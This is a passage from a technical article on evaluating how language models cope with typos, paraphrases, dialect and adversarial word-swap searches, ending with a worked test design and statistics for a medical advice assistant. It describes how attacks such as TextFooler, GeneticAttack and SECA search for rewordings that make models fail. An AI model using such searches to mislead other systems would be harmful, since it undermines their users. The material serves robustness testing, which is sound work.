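worst-case accuracy = (1/m) × Σ (minimum of c(x) over every x in S)

searched accuracy = (1/m) × Σ (minimum of c(x) over every x in T)

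T contains the versions from S that a search tried on the model. The minimum is 1 only if the model answers every version correctly. If T always includes the original question, the attack success rate is 1 − (searched accuracy / accuracy on the originals).

Searched accuracy is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because a search that tries only some of the versions can miss wrong answers but can't add any.

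By the same reasoning, if a stricter constraint set S′ lies inside S, any model's worst-case accuracy over S′ is at least as high as over S. A higher score under stricter rules is therefore no evidence of a better model.

Average-case accuracy can rise or fall. Take the earlier example of ten questions with four altered versions each, where the average was 70% and the worst case 40%. Suppose a new rule bans one version of each question. If it bans a version the model got wrong whenever possible, the average rises to 80% and the worst case to 60%. If it bans a version the model got right whenever possible, the average falls to 63% and the worst case stays at 40%.

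Searched accuracy usually rises under stricter rules, but it can fall. If a rule stops TextFooler from replacing "close" with "shut", TextFooler may try "seal" instead and find a failure it would otherwise have missed.

This assumes that the stricter set is part of the old one. A tester who replaces word swaps with questions from a user log has a different set, and its worst-case score may be higher or lower.

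### One average, three patterns of failure

Suppose a model answers 98% of altered questions correctly. The table shows three ways the other 2% could arise and, for each, the share of questions that would fail at least once as a tester tries more random versions.

| Pattern of failures | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each version of every question fails independently with probability 0.02 | 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
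| A tenth of the questions fail on a fifth of their versions | 2% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| 2% of the questions fail on every version | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The top row uses the earlier formula for random tries, with q = 2%, so 64% of the questions fail at least once in 50 tries. Any other pattern with the same average gives between 2% and 64% in 50 random tries, though a guided search could find more.

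The models in all three rows have the same average-case accuracy, so someone who asks a single question has a 2% chance of a wrong answer from any of them. But an attacker who can keep rewording a question until the model errs will succeed with most questions in the top row and very few in the bottom row.

Real models probably fall somewhere in between. Llama 3.2 3B, one of SECA's targets, failed on 4% of the original questions in one trial and on 47% at least once in 30 trials. If every question had independently had a 4% chance of failure in each trial, about 71% would have failed at least once, so some questions must have been much more prone to failure than others.

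The top row also shows why a drop in attack success may have little to do with naturalness. Suppose each question has 50 versions, and a tester deletes half of them at random. The average stays at about 98%, but the share of questions with at least one failure falls from 64% to 40%. To show that naturalness matters, a tester would have to compare a naturalness filter with a random filter that removes the same number of versions.

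### Making TextFooler keep the meaning

Morris and colleagues studied two attacks that swap words for near-synonyms. They used TextFooler against BERT and GeneticAttack against an LSTM, an older kind of neural network. GeneticAttack keeps a pool of altered texts and repeatedly changes and recombines the most promising ones. For each attack and set of reviews, the researchers had ten people compare each of 100 successful alterations with its original.

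Earlier studies often asked people only how similar two texts were, but people tend to call sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. Morris and colleagues instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed that an acceptable attack should average at least 4. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. In one of TextFooler's alterations, a "surprisingly romantic ride" became a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". But the judges often disagreed, and the most popular of the five ratings got only about half the votes on average.

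LanguageTool found added grammar errors in 32% of GeneticAttack's alterations, compared with half of TextFooler's. Across both attacks, the figure was 38%.

The researchers then built TFAdjusted, which uses TextFooler's search with stricter filters:

- The cosine similarity between a word and its replacement must be at least 0.9, up from 0.5.
- The similarity between the original and altered text must be at least 0.98, according to a new sentence encoder.
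- LanguageTool must find no new errors.

The two similarity thresholds are based on people's judgments of pairs of words and pairs of texts. The table shows the results for BERT on three review datasets and two entailment datasets.

| | IMDB | Yelp | Movie Review | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | – | – |
| Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | – | – |
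| Success rate, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Success rate, TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |

Almost all of this drop came from the word and sentence filters, which require close similarity in meaning. When Morris and colleagues turned off only the grammar check, the attack's success rate rose by less than 2 points on every dataset. Turning off only the sentence filter raised it by 18 to 31 points, and turning off only the word filter raised it by 42 to 73.

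The researchers also compared the two search methods under the same filters, using BERT and the Movie Review sentences. GeneticAttack's search succeeded more often than TextFooler's with both the loose filters (95.0% vs. 91.1%) and the strict ones (12.0% vs. 10.6%). Jin and colleagues had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than GeneticAttack's developers had for their own attack, but TextFooler had used looser filters, so its higher rate was not evidence of a better search. Similarly, a lower success rate under stricter filters does not show that a model is more robust.

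### Whether BERT was more robust than reported

It is tempting to conclude that BERT had been robust all along. Morris and colleagues make a narrower claim, which is that models are relatively robust to current synonym attacks when the swaps have to preserve meaning and grammar. They leave open how BERT would cope with paraphrases of whole sentences. The broader conclusion depends on five premises:

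1. TextFooler's loose filters let through many invalid alterations.
2. The strict filters blocked only invalid alterations.
3. When the strict search failed, there was no failure to find.
4. The strict filters allow the rewordings that people actually use.
5. Results for classifying reviews and sentence pairs also hold for question answering.

Some of TextFooler's successful attacks were clearly unfair. One review described a story as "powerful enough" to leave the screen sizzling. TextFooler replaced "powerful" with "pompous", and BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative. The new prediction was arguably right, because the replacement made the review less favourable.

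But the strict filters probably also blocked many valid attacks that made the model fail. If a swap changes a review's meaning but not whether it is favourable, the original label is still correct. Readers gave TextFooler's altered reviews their original label 92% of the time in Jin and colleagues' study and 86% in Dyrmishi and colleagues'. If similar shares apply here, at most about one in seven successful attacks was invalid, yet the strict filters cut the number of successful attacks on reviews by 84% to 94%. The true share of invalid attacks is uncertain, because human checkers rejected far more of the attacks in Adversarial GLUE.

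There is better evidence that few failures remained for the strict search to find. Under the strict filters, TextFooler's search used an average of 27 queries per sentence. GeneticAttack's used about 4,400, but its success rate was only 1.4 percentage points higher, so more searching of this kind would probably have found little. However, this comparison covers only one dataset, and both searches could only swap words.

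That restriction undermines the fourth premise. Swapping words for close synonyms can't turn "When did the town close the bridge to cars?" into "which year did cars lose the use of the bridge". Natural rewordings are therefore not a subset of word swaps, so the rule that a smaller set gives an equal or higher worst-case accuracy doesn't apply. BERT's worst-case accuracy over natural rewordings could even be lower than its accuracy under TextFooler. SECA, which can rewrite a whole question, found fluent rewordings that misled newer models.

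The experiments also don't show what would happen in question answering. A review often has several words that reveal the writer's opinion, whereas the answer to a question about the Ostrey bridge may depend on one word, such as "opened" or "closed". Replacing that word could easily make the gold answer wrong, and a model that misreads it has few other clues to the answer.

The results do support a smaller conclusion, that TextFooler's success rate was a poor measure of how BERT handles close synonyms.

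### Whether natural changes do more harm than corrupted text

Testers who use typos and word swaps usually hope the results predict how a model will handle real questions. In NoiseQA, scores dropped by different amounts in the artificial and natural versions, but RoBERTa scored higher than BERT in both. An artificial test may therefore rank models correctly even if its scores don't accurately predict how many errors users will see.

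In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of change on a wider range of tasks and concluded that natural changes generally do more harm. GPT-4o made up to 17 kinds of change to items from six tasks, with about 100 altered items for each kind and task. The corruptions were misspellings, changed capitals and altered punctuation. The natural changes included casual wording, passive sentences, negation and Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore. People checked the altered items, but nobody wrote them for their own purposes, so they are natural only in being fluent.

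The FLUKE score is the percentage of answers that flip in either direction. The table gives some of the scores on GSM8K, the task closest to ordinary question answering.

| Change | Average of five models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 0.8 | 1 |
| Punctuation | 1.4 | 1 |
| Capitals | 2.2 | 1 |
| Replacing a word, for example with a synonym | 1.8 | 2 |
| Singlish | 3.0 | 1 |
| Casual wording | 4.0 | 4 |
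| Negation | 12.8 | 7 |

Apart from negation, the differences are small. With 100 items, the 95% interval for GPT-5 is 0.2 to 5.4 for misspellings and 1.6 to 9.8 for casual wording, so this test can't show which is worse.

Negation is a different kind of test because it often changes the correct answer. In the film-review task, it changed the correct label of 53% of the items. In one math problem, a class has 12 boys and 12 girls, and a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are on the varsity team. The question is how many students are not on the team, and the answer is 17. After GPT-4o changed "are on varsity" to "are not on varsity", the answer became 7. Otmakhova and colleagues updated the answers to such items, so the scoring is fair. But a model that still answers 17 has missed a change that matters, which is the opposite failure from changing its answer in response to an edit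 that doesn't matter.

The published averages exaggerate the gap between misspellings and Singlish. Otmakhova and colleagues give 2.9 for misspellings and 13.3 for Singlish, but the two figures seem to cover different tasks. The misspelling figure matches an average over only the three tasks, out of six, on which misspellings had the least effect. Averaging the published results over all six tasks gives about 4.0 for misspellings and 9.6 for Singlish, so Singlish has about twice the effect of misspellings, not nearly five times.

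The amount of altered text also differs, since a misspelling affects one word and a translation into Singlish may affect most of the problem. The gap between their scores varied with model size. On GSM8K, the smallest Llama 3.1 model scored 10 for both misspellings and Singlish, while the two larger ones scored 2 for misspellings and 6 for Singlish. Typos were a reasonable stand-in for dialect only in the smallest model.

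### Why FLUKE and Brittlebench seem to disagree

Romanou and colleagues appear to have found the opposite in Brittlebench, where word-level corruption lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points and paraphrases lowered it by only 0.4. Several differences between the tests could explain this.

Brittlebench corrupts text much more heavily, putting typos in about half of the words. Its reported losses also come from the most harmful change in each family.

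The natural changes also differ: Brittlebench's are paraphrases, mostly in standard English, while FLUKE's most harmful ones include negation, which often changes the answer, and a dialect that probably makes up little of the models' training data.

Improvements reduce the loss in Brittlebench but raise the score in FLUKE. Random changes in a model's answers also raise the FLUKE score.

The results conflict much less where the tests are similar. FLUKE's word replacements are the closest match to Brittlebench's paraphrases, and they changed few of the models' results on GSM8K. Neither study shows that natural text is harder or easier in general. The amount of change, and whether it alters the correct answer, seem to matter more than whether the change is called natural.

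### Training on artificial examples

*DuQM* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether training a model on artificial perturbations helps it with natural ones. The task was question matching, in which a model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. The researchers altered Chinese questions from a search engine's log and kept an altered question only if a user had also typed it. Both questions in most pairs are therefore naturally occurring, but the mix of changes isn't representative because the researchers chose which ones to include.

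Most of the pairs in DuQM look alike but differ in meaning, such as a request for flights from Beijing to Shanghai and one for flights from Shanghai to Beijing. BERT got 14.5% of pairs of this type right, and a large version of RoBERTa got 52.0%. This RoBERTa model scored 73.8% on DuQM as a whole, compared with 87.7% on the ordinary benchmark.

Zhu and colleagues also ran TextFooler and PWWS, another synonym attack, on the ordinary benchmark. Reviewers then selected and labelled the natural examples from each attack's output. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on these sets before and after training with artificial examples.

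| Training data | PWWS, all | PWWS, natural | TextFooler, all | TextFooler, natural | DuQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 58.1 | 81.5 | 57.1 | 87.8 | 73.8 |
| With PWWS examples added | 97.6 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 87.6 | 75.2 |
| With TextFooler examples added | 78.5 | 83.8 | 80.8 | 82.0 | 71.4 |

Training on PWWS examples raised accuracy by 39.5 points on new PWWS examples, but by only 0.3 points on natural examples and 1.4 on DuQM. Training on TextFooler examples lowered accuracy on DuQM by 2.4 points. A large gain on an artificial test was a poor guide to performance on natural questions. The training examples kept their original labels even if a word swap had changed the meaning, so the model may partly have learned to repeat wrong labels.

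Morris and colleagues found even less benefit in a similar experiment. Training BERT on altered film reviews made no significant difference to its robustness, even against the attacks that had produced the reviews. Jin and colleagues had reported an improvement, which Morris and colleagues suspect came from chance variation between training runs.

In the top row of the table, RoBERTa scored 57.1% on all of TextFooler's examples but 87.8% on those that human reviewers judged natural, about the same as on ordinary questions. Swapping a single word can easily change whether two questions match, so invalid examples may be more common here than in film reviews. But the reviewers may also have discarded some valid examples that looked odd. Each natural set has only 200 examples, so differences of a few points mean little.

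### Real misspellings at an unrealistic rate

In *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues, 2025), the more natural errors did the most harm. The researchers tested six open models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, on four sets of maths questions. They compared three kinds of noise:

- A program inserted stray punctuation at three doses.
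- R²ATA is an existing set of keyboard-style typos that an attack placed in important words to mislead models.
- WikiTypo is a list of misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history, which a program used to replace words in the questions.

WikiTypo lowered accuracy by about 8% on average, more than the largest amount of added punctuation did. R²ATA lowered it only slightly more than the smallest amount did. Alavi and colleagues conclude that human typos are the main weakness, and suggest that a misspelling can make a word unrecognizable to a model in a way that stray punctuation doesn't.

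However, a published example suggests that dose and validity could explain the result. In one altered GSM8K problem, about 22 of the 52 words (42%) are wrong, compared with 7% when people retyped questions for NoiseQA. In the original problem, Janet eats three of her ducks' 16 eggs, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The altered version changes "She eats three for breakfast" to "The eats three por breakfast" and "with four" to "Width four". The model's solution had the ducks eating three eggs and left out the four used for baking, so its answer was $26 instead of $18.

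People do make these misspellings, but nobody would make so many in one question. The program also replaced words without regard to context, which is how "She" became "The". The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show how often a person could still solve the altered problems.

Alavi and colleagues also had each model answer every problem up to 25 times and took the most common answer. This raised average accuracy from 65.8% to 77.4%. But the attack success rate hardly changed, and for WikiTypo it usually stayed above 10%. Majority voting removes many random errors, so the remaining failures probably occur on the same questions each time, as in the bottom row of the 50-tries table. Either missing information in the altered text or a consistent weakness in reading misspelled words would produce that pattern.

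None of these three studies compares artificial and natural changes at the same amount of change and the same share of valid questions, so they can't show that a change does more or less harm because people produced it. But they give little reason to think that a model's score on artificial text predicts its score on natural text.

### What each score can support

The table below shows what a tester can conclude from each kind of score about ordinary users, rare failures and hostile users. The bottom row applies to tests such as Wu and colleagues' failure sets, where models' scores usually fell far more than on unselected edits.

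| Score | Ordinary users | Rare failures | Hostile users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on a representative sample of real questions | Estimates how often users like these get a correct answer | If 300 random questions produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below 1% | Says little, because attackers don't write typical questions |
| Average accuracy on artificial perturbations | Applies only to those changes at that dose | Estimates how often those changes cause failures, but not how often users meet them | Says little, unless attackers make random changes of the same kind |
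| Worst-case accuracy, from a complete search | Gives a minimum for average accuracy on the same questions and constraint set | Shows how many questions have at least one failing version, but not how likely a user is to write it | Gives a guarantee for these questions if attackers can use only versions in the set |
| Searched accuracy with strict naturalness rules | Doesn't estimate how often users meet failures | Valid failures prove that a weakness exists, but a failed search doesn't prove that there is none | Shows how the model resists this search and budget, while other attackers may do better |
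| Searched accuracy with loose rules | Says almost nothing | Shows a weakness only if people confirm that the altered questions are valid | Is useful if attackers don't need natural text |
| Accuracy on questions chosen because models failed on them | Overstates how often failures occur | Shows which weaknesses other models share | Shows whether known failures also work on another model |

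## What a more natural and stronger test would need

A test that is both more natural and more aggressive needs at least two scores, one for ordinary use and one for rare failures. Suppose a health service wants to test an assistant that answers typed and spoken questions about symptoms. One invented item reads:

> My father is 71. This morning his left arm and the left side of his face went numb for half an hour. He feels fine now. How soon does he need care?

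A man's daughter might type "dad 71 arm n face numb this morning ok now shud he see dr". The gold answer is that he needs emergency care at once, since brief numbness in the arm and face can be a sign of a small stroke.

### State the claim and the users

The tester first writes down the claim the test will check. Here it could be "When adults in the UK type or speak an English question about new symptoms, the assistant tells them how urgently they need care." The claim is about the whole service, so the test has to include users with strong accents and speech-recognition errors. The claim doesn't cover people who try to trick the assistant, so the altered questions should resemble ordinary ones.

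Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) found in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* that a claim about users needs evidence from users. They gave each of 1,298 people in the UK up to two of ten invented medical scenarios. The participants chose a level of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups each consulted one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a fourth used whatever they would normally use at home.

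When the models received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. Part of the gap arose because people often left out a correct suggestion the model had given them. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, so a test of the assistant's replies could detect only the fall from about 95% to about 69%. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

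### Collect what people write and say

*Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2024), a review of how to test search systems, lists two usual sources of real queries: a log of what users typed, and people who write queries for a stated need. The health service can use both.

A tester can use a log to estimate how common each kind of question is. If 120 of 1,000 randomly chosen questions are strings of keywords, their estimated share is 12%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 14%. A dialect that makes up 1% of the log would supply only about ten questions, too few to measure accuracy. The tester can collect more questions in that dialect and still give them a combined weight of 1% in the average.

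But logs have no gold answers, and a doctor writing them later can't ask the person who typed "arm numb, ok now" about their face. Logs also contain private information. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations with personal information already removed, but still releases no conversation text, only identifiers, labels, simulated messages, prompts and code. Health questions are harder to anonymise, because an age, a job or a recent journey can both identify a person and determine the right answer.

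Asking people to write questions avoids much of this. Bean and colleagues' participants gave informed consent and wrote about invented patients, and doctors had already agreed on the correct level of care for each one. This method can also yield a lot of variety. According to Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026), in *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, 263 crowdworkers wrote 10,835 queries for the 100 stated needs in the search benchmark UQV100, and 5,744 of those queries were distinct. One weakness of elicited questions is that nobody writing them is frightened or in pain. Participants may also copy words from the scenario. The tester can use elicited questions as the test items and use the log to decide how many of each kind to include.

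For speech, people should describe the scenario aloud in their own words, and both the service's own recogniser and a person should transcribe the recordings. If a caller says "he couldn't feel his arm" and the recogniser writes "he could feel his arm", the assistant may give the wrong advice even if it interprets the transcript correctly. Running the assistant on both transcripts separates recognition errors from the assistant's own errors.

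Machine-written questions can contain knowledge the user lacks. One information need in UQV100 concerns a friend worried about mad cow disease after a trip to the UK. A person might search for "mad cow disease symptoms in humans", while a language model wrote "NHS guidance prion disease symptoms classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob". Ma and colleagues looked for such terms in 77,004 queries from eight models. After excluding very common words, they flagged terms that were prominent in relevant documents but absent from the stated need and from every human query for it.

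Flagged terms made up 7.4% of the meaningful terms and appeared in 97 of the 100 topics. Human reviewers confirmed about 68% of a sample, which would put the true figure nearer 5%. The total also seems to include queries from models that Ma and colleagues had given relevant documents, so ordinary use may produce fewer flagged terms. No prompt eliminated the problem, but filtering the finished queries removed 99% of it. A tester could apply the same filter to machine paraphrases of health questions.

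### How closely simulated users match real ones

A language model can also play the user for a whole conversation. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) recommends simulated users partly because they reduce the need for sensitive data. Whether they can replace real users depends on how closely they behave like them.

Simulated patients behaved quite differently from people in the test closest to the health service's case, in which Bean and colleagues repeated their study with GPT-4o as the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people had. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did. Scenarios in which they found it easy to choose the right level of care were only slightly easier for people, and their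 success at naming conditions was unrelated to people's.

Simulated customers differ from real ones too. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 airline and shopping tasks. The best simulator scored 76.0 on a 0-to-100 index of similarity to human users, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. The customer-service assistant completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, which tended to give every detail at once and rarely showed annoyance. A prompt describing how people behave lowered one simulator's overall similarity score from 70.9 to 64.6.

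The choice of simulator also affects the results. In *Lost in Simulation*, replacing one Claude model with another as the simulated customer raised the assistant's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. Compared with results from real users, the simulated results had an average error of 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, whom the assistant also served less well. Tests that rely on simulated users could therefore miss a problem that affects one group of real users.

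These studies mostly used models from 2025 or earlier, but newer simulators also differ from people. Huang took WildChat conversations in which ChatGPT had challenged or endorsed the user's belief, and had newer models write the user's next message. The table shows how often real and simulated users disputed the reply or insisted on their view. The real users' figures vary slightly because the simulators were not all tested on the same conversations.

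| Simulator | Real users, after a challenge | Real users, after an endorsement | Simulator, after a challenge | Simulator, after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.5% | 8.2% | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19.7% | 7.9% | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 21.4% | 9.4% | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.2% | 9.4% | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.2% | 9.4% | 13.5% | 7.1% |

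Luna objected equally often whether the assistant had agreed or disagreed with it, and responded mainly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a false belief, Luna disputed the endorsement 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users. It sometimes corrected the belief it was supposed to hold. A simulated daughter who knows that brief numbness can mean a stroke would likewise make the health test too easy. Language models did all the labelling in this study, and the main judge was Sol itself, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

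Single messages are easier to imitate than whole conversations. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) compared 998 real WildChat messages with an LLM's reconstructions of them. An LLM judge rated the real message as more like a user's in 63.2% of pairs and the reconstruction in 11.8%, with the rest tied.

Training a simulator specially may help, but perhaps only on the kind of task the training covers. In *HumanLM* (2026), 111 people wrote replies to Reddit posts, compared them with simulated ones, and reported that the specially trained simulator matched their opinions and tone better than the alternatives did. Yet a version of it scored only 46.9 on the similarity index for customer-service tasks. *PSI-Bench* (2026) found that simulated patients with depression also differ from real patients, and that the size of the difference depends on the model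 and the simulation method.

Simulated users are therefore better for finding possible failures than for estimating how often real users encounter them. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* recommends repeating a subset of the tasks, including easy and hard ones, with human users to check whether the main conclusions still hold.

### Have clinicians answer the altered questions

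Most people don't know the gold answer to a medical question, so clinicians have to check validity. Three clinicians could read only the daughter's message and choose a level of care. If at least two choose emergency care, the message counts as valid. Other clinicians should answer the plain version as a baseline. An LLM judge can screen the messages first, but the judges in SECA and perturber made too many errors to replace people.

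Some real messages will fail this check. "dads arm went numb earlier, is that bad" doesn't mention his face or his age, and a clinician might want to know more before deciding. Such messages are common. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. The tester shouldn't count these messages in the accuracy score, but can report separately how often the assistant asks for the missing facts.

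### Search under a stated budget

Collected messages contain only what a sample of people happened to write. To find rarer failures, the tester can search a larger set of altered questions modelled on those messages. The tester might allow changes to spelling, word order and everyday vocabulary, as well as hesitations or irrelevant remarks like those in the sample. The rules could cap the number of errors per question at the 95th percentile of the collected messages, and forbid changes to any symptom, number, duration, side of the body or negation.

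Even these rules need human review. A paraphrasing program might replace "his arm went numb" with "his arm fell asleep", which means nearly the same thing but suggests a harmless cause.

Suppose a tester tries 200 altered versions of each of 100 questions that the assistant answers correctly when unaltered. As before, if the assistant errs at random 2% of the time, it would fail at least once on about 98 of the 100 questions. So the tester should run each failing version five more times and count it only if the assistant is wrong at least three times. A version with a 2% chance of error would meet that threshold less than once in 10,000 attempts.

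The tester should also try 200 randomly chosen versions of each question from the same constraint set and confirm any failures in the same way. If the random versions cause almost as many failures as the search does, the search has added little. Finally, clinicians should answer the versions that caused confirmed failures, without seeing the originals.

### Use fresh questions and several writers

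Bean and colleagues wrote new scenarios based on UK clinical guidance, to make it less likely that the models had memorised the answers. Three doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answer, listed the conditions they would consider. Ten scenarios were enough for that study, but too few to represent the questions a health service receives. The tester should also keep some new questions private, because later models may be trained on any that are published.

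The paraphrases should not all come from one model family, since text from a language model, or from a model's own family, may be unusually easy for models. People could write a third of the paraphrases and two model families the rest, so that the tester can compare accuracy by writer. The judge should come from a third family. Bean and colleagues used GPT-4o for every simulated patient, including those who consulted GPT-4o, so their simulation can't show whether a model handles its own wording better.

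### Test whether a drop is real

Suppose the tester has 500 questions, each about a different medical need, with a plain version and a valid version from a user. The assistant answers 440 of the plain versions correctly (88%) and 425 of the user versions (85%).

| | User version right | User version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain version right | 410 | 30 |
| Plain version wrong | 15 | 45 |

Thirty answers turn wrong and 15 turn right, so the net drop is 15 out of 500, or 3 points, and 9% of the answers flip. McNemar's test checks whether the flips lean in one direction more than chance would explain. If b answers turn wrong and c turn right, its statistic is

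(b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 15)² / (30 + 15) = 5.0

If the wording made no difference, an imbalance at least this large in either direction would occur in about 2.5% of tests (p ≈ 0.025). An exact calculation gives p = 0.036, so the evidence for a drop is reasonable but not overwhelming. The 95% interval for the drop is about 0.4 to 5.6 points.

An unpaired comparison uses only the totals, as if the tester had asked two unrelated sets of 500 questions. Because one set could then be harder than the other, the interval widens, running from a loss of 7.2 points to a gain of 1.2, and the p-value rises to about 0.16. An unpaired test would need about 1,300 questions in each set to match the precision of the paired test.

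Repeated runs on the unchanged questions show how many answers flip by chance. If 7.5% flip between identical runs, as Hu and colleagues found, most of the 9% could be random. Random flips should go equally often in both directions, so they don't explain the drop, but they make it harder to measure. Averaging several runs reduces this problem.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the total variance into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the model's random answers. Averaging repeated answers reduces only the second part. In the example, the variance of a single paired difference is 0.09 − 0.03², or 0.089. A flip rate of 7.5% between identical runs accounts for 0.075 of this if the user versions are equally noisy, which leaves 0.014 for real differences between questions. With ten runs of each version, the random part shrinks to 0.0075 and the total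 to about 0.022. This halves the margin of error from 2.6 points to 1.3, but takes 10,000 replies instead of 1,000.

Wang finds a similar benefit when comparing two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one unpaired run, the difference between the models has to be about 11 points to be statistically significant. Either pairing or averaging alone reduces the required difference to about 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

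These calculations assume the 500 questions are independent. Ten rewordings each of 50 questions would give less information, because a model that fails on one rewording of a question will probably fail on several others. The tester should also choose the main comparison in advance. Someone who tests 20 kinds of change separately can expect about one "significant" drop by chance, even if none of the changes affects accuracy.

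### Report the scores separately

Here is how the health service might report its results. The numbers continue the invented example.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| User versions that clinicians found valid | 500 of 540 (93%) |
| Accuracy on plain versions | 88% |
| Average-case accuracy on valid user versions | 85% |
| Drop, with 95% interval | 3 points (0.4 to 5.6) |
| Answers that flipped between plain and user versions | 9% |
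| Answers that flipped between identical runs | 7.5% |
| Questions on which the search found a confirmed failure | 19 of 100 |
| Those failures that clinicians found valid | 14 of 19 (74%) |
| Searched accuracy, with 200 versions per question | 86% |
| Accuracy with 200 random versions per question | 91% |

The 85% estimates how often users who give enough information get the right advice, provided that the 500 messages match the log. Clinicians may reject more spoken messages than typed ones, so after removing the invalid messages, the tester has to check again that the rest match the log. The 86% means that the search found valid failures on 14 of the 100 questions. It is not comparable with the 85%, because the search used only questions that the assistant had initially answered correctly.

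A health service also needs to know whether the assistant's wrong advice is too cautious or not cautious enough. Sending someone with a cold to hospital wastes time, but telling the father to stay at home could kill him. Each accuracy figure should therefore come with separate counts of the two kinds of error. The test should also report results separately for typed questions, spoken questions and each large group of users.

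### Whether strong models need a separate test

All this takes a lot of work, and it might be unnecessary if models become robust simply by getting better at a task. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that models do, and that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness separately.

One study tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, ranging from film reviews (IMDB) to graduate-level science (GPQA). Each question appeared in 24 configurations that combined two prompt templates, two or four worked examples, three kinds of formatting or added noise, and two settings for output randomness. A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

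Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On IMDB, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and gave the same answer every time on 81% to 94% of the reviews. If a model with 97% accuracy made its errors independently, it would get all 24 versions right for only 48% of the reviews (0.97²⁴). Its errors must therefore be concentrated on a few difficult reviews, which supports the argument that models handle easy questions well however the prompt presents them.

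Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found a similar pattern in ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables, where accuracy and robustness had a correlation of 0.91 across datasets.

But the datasets differ widely in difficulty, with accuracies from 34% to 97%, which makes a strong overall correlation easier to find. That correlation is less useful for comparing two good models on the same task. On BoolQ, the yes/no reading test, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by only one point in accuracy, but the larger model was robust on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%.

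A model can also be consistent but wrong. ToRR's robustness score is high when a model's score stays the same across versions, even if the model is always wrong. On one of ToRR's sets, about financial reports, the least accurate model had the highest robustness score, 0.63, with an accuracy of only 4%.

The experiment also leaves out most of the changes that matter to the health service. A language model paraphrased the prompt template once for each dataset, but nobody reworded the individual questions. The configurations included no realistic typing errors, speech transcripts, dialects or competing facts. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested neither closed models nor strong attacks. Brittlebench's heavier noise did lower closed models' scores, and Romanou and colleagues conclude that average performance can't replace a robustness test.

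The two views are compatible if the argument applies only to tasks that a model has mastered and to light changes in the prompt. An assistant that answers nearly every collected user message correctly probably doesn't need a separate test of tabs and extra spaces. But the health service has to measure the assistant's accuracy on those messages to know this. The models in Bean and colleagues' study named conditions correctly about 95% of the time from complete scenarios, but much less often in conversations with people.

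A model with high average accuracy can also make rare, dangerous mistakes. Even on IMDB, between 6% and 19% of the reviews got a different answer in at least one of the 24 configurations. In Bean and colleagues' study, two people sent the model very similar descriptions of a brain haemorrhage. One got advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. We can't tell whether the wording or chance caused the difference without running both messages repeatedly.
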